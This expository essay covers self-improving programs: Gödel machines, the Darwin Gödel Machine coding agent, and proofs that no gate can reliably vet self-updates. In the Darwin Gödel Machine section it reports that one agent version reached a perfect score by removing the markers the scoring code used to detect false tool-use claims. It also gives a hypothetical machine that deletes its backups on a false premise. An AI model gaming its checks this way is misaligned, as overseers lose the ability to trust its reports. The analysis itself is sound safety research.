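*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003), published ten years before the work on tiling agents, describes a program that rewrites itself whenever it proves that the rewrite is useful. The program starts with an ordinary, possibly poor, method for dealing with its surroundings and a routine that searches for proofs. Its premises describe its hardware, its initial code, what is known about the environment, the resources each operation uses, and the utility it should maximise. It can also add observations of its own memory as premises, each marked with the time of the observation so that it does not contradict later ones.

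The search routine produces a candidate rewrite and looks for a proof of what Schmidhuber calls the *target theorem*:

- The utility of switching to the candidate at time t is higher than the utility of leaving the program as it is at time t.

The theorem includes the time t because proving and checking take time. When the machine finds a proof, it checks whether t has passed. If not, it waits until t and then hands control to the candidate, which may replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

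In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a machine starts with a general learning method that takes a very long time to set up, in a world where pressing a lever over and over earns the highest reward. The machine may find a short proof that it should abandon the set-up and start pressing. It only has to prove that switching has higher utility than continuing the set-up, without calculating either utility exactly.

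Schmidhuber proves that every rewrite the machine makes is "globally optimal". In the target theorem, the alternative to switching now is "leaving the program as it is", which includes continuing to search. If the machine would do better by waiting for a later candidate, then switching now has the lower utility and the theorem is false. So the machine does not switch to the first small improvement it finds if waiting for a better one has higher utility.

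This claim only compares switching with waiting, and does not show that the new program is the best one possible. Schmidhuber points out that the machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove to be one. He argues that this should not worry us, because humans cannot do much either about a rewrite whose value cannot be proved. But engineers routinely adopt changes that nobody has proved to be improvements, because the changes worked when somebody tried them.

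The theorem also assumes only that the machine's premises are consistent. Like the chicken rule, the argument needs a sound theory, one that proves only true statements. Suppose one premise states that the machine's memory never fails. This is false but contradicts nothing else in the theory. The machine can then prove a false target theorem, that deleting its backups would save time at no risk, and it deletes them.

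The search is optimal in a weak sense. It divides its time among all possible proof-generating programs, giving shorter ones more, so it takes at most some constant times as long as the best of them would take alone. The constant does not grow with the difficulty of the problem, but it can be enormous. With ten possible instructions and a proof-generating program 20 instructions long, it is around 10<sup>20</sup>. Schmidhuber answers that the machine can rewrite its own searcher, but it must first find the proof for that rewrite with the slow searcher.

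Fallenstein and Soares argue that the Löbian obstacle affects the Gödel machine in two ways. First, the machine cannot prove that its own theory is consistent, so it cannot show that a successor with the same theory will make only good rewrites. Second, it has trouble proving that a rewrite is better than staying unchanged. If its theory were inconsistent, the unchanged machine might accept any proposal, including, by luck, the best one. Since the theory cannot rule out its own inconsistency, it cannot rule out that staying unchanged would turn out that well.

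The lever example avoids both difficulties. The rewritten program only presses a lever, so nobody has to rely on its proofs, and no program could collect more utility than one that starts pressing immediately. Schmidhuber writes that a proof of the target theorem automatically covers all the later rewrites that the current one affects, which is correct because the theorem is about total utility. But this also makes such proofs hard to find when the new program will keep rewriting itself.

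### Tests instead of proofs

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) drops the requirement of a proof. It describes a coding agent made up of a language model and ordinary code that lets the model read files, edit them and run commands. The agent edits this code to produce a new version of itself, and the system tests the new version on a set of programming tasks. The language model stays the same. The system keeps an archive of versions instead of just the best one, because a version with a mediocre score sometimes leads to a good one later.

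Over 80 rounds, the agent's score on SWE-bench, a collection of real programming problems, rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. In February 2026, OpenAI judged that SWE-bench Verified, the commonly used version of the benchmark, was no longer useful, because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

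No comparable record exists for a system that waits for proofs of its target theorem. But a test score is evidence only about what the test measures. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop the agent from falsely claiming to have used tools. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring code needed to detect such claims.

### A gate that is always right

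Any self-improving system of this sort needs a *gate*, a procedure that accepts or rejects each proposed new version. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no gate which always reaches a decision can accept all the real improvements and nothing else.

They used a very simple measure of quality. A program scores 1 if it eventually outputs 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise it scores 0. Suppose the current program outputs 0, so its score is 0. Now consider a candidate that contains a copy of the gate and does the following:

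1. Run the gate on the proposal to replace the current program with this candidate.
2. If the gate accepts, output 0.
3. If the gate rejects, output 1.

Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result about programs, guarantees that a candidate can refer to its own code in this way. If the gate accepts the candidate, the candidate scores 0 and is no improvement. If the gate rejects it, the candidate scores 1 and is a real improvement, so the gate is wrong either way. Similarly, an agent with the chicken rule does the opposite of what its theory predicts.

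A weaker requirement is that the gate find just one improvement in a list of proposals, if there is one. Moser and colleagues show that this is impossible too, even when the searching program can read the code that generates the list. The list can begin with a candidate that outputs 0 if the search selects it and 1 if it does not, followed by endless copies of the current program. Selecting the candidate then makes it useless, while passing over it means missing the only improvement on the list.

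A gate that tosses coins does no better. If its chance of error were at most one third for every proposal, a slower program could work through all the possible coin tosses, take the majority answer, and always be right. Keeping the gate's code secret makes it harder to write the proposal that defeats it, but that proposal still exists. And a proposer that sees which of its earlier proposals were accepted can gradually learn to predict the gate.

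The theorem does not cover a gate that relies on a human's answer, because a human is not a program that always halts. A human would not necessarily do better, though.

### How much of this is Rice's theorem?

Most of the result about gates was already known. Henry Rice proved in 1953 that if a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, then no program can decide for every program whether it has that property. Once the current program is fixed, "scores higher than the current program" is such a property, and Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their first theorem comes close to restating Rice's.

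The paper adds an explicit candidate that defeats each gate, which Rice's theorem does not supply, and the result about searching a list, which does not follow directly from the theorem. It claims no new mathematical techniques. Its value lies more in showing what the old ones imply for a system that reviews its own updates.

The theorem also leaves safety easy to achieve, since a gate that rejects everything never accepts a bad update. A less extreme gate, like the Gödel machine's, accepts an update only if it comes with a valid proof that it is an improvement. If the gate's theory is sound, it accepts only real improvements, but it misses infinitely many of them. A program can list every update such a gate would accept, but no program can list every real improvement, because that would require establishing, for each current program that never outputs 1, that it never will. If the gate missed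 only finitely many improvements, someone could add them to the first list by hand and make it complete.

Schmidhuber had already considered Rice's theorem and thought it mattered little in practice, because it concerns programs that must handle infinitely many possible inputs, while a real machine encounters a limited number of events in its lifetime. The rest of Moser and colleagues' paper partly supports his view.

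### Measured scores and true scores

Suppose the gate is given a fixed number of candidate programs and allows each at most T steps to output 1. A candidate that takes longer scores 0. The gate can then run every candidate and accept one that scores higher than the current program. This procedure always halts, identifies every candidate on the list that improves the measured score, and accepts only a candidate that does.

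The candidate that was good if rejected is now harmless. To make its behavior depend on the gate's verdict, it has to run the gate inside itself. But the gate runs each candidate for up to T steps, so running the gate takes more than T steps. The candidate runs out of time and scores 0.

This guarantee applies only to the measured score. Moser and colleagues constructed a series of updates that each raise the measured score and lower the true one. Suppose there are ten tasks, and the true score is the number of tasks that a program eventually gets right. The first version gets them all right, but always takes slightly longer than T steps. Each update makes the program fast on one task and wrong on another:

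| Version | Right within T steps | Right but too slow | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gate accepts all five updates, and the program loses half its abilities. The time limit alone causes this loss. None of these programs refers to itself or to the gate, and nobody designed them to defeat it.

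The series proves that such a decline is possible, but not that it is common. The risk is lower when timeouts are generous for the tasks than when a designer shortens them to save money. Moser and colleagues recommend using a short limit for routine updates and occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer one. In the example, a limit long enough for the slow answers would give version 0 a score of 10 and version 5 a score of 5.

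The designer has to guess how long the tests must be. The damage can be undone only if version 0 still exists, for example in an archive like the Darwin Gödel Machine's. Moser and colleagues leave open how quickly the true score can fall when the proposals adapt to the schedule of the longer tests.
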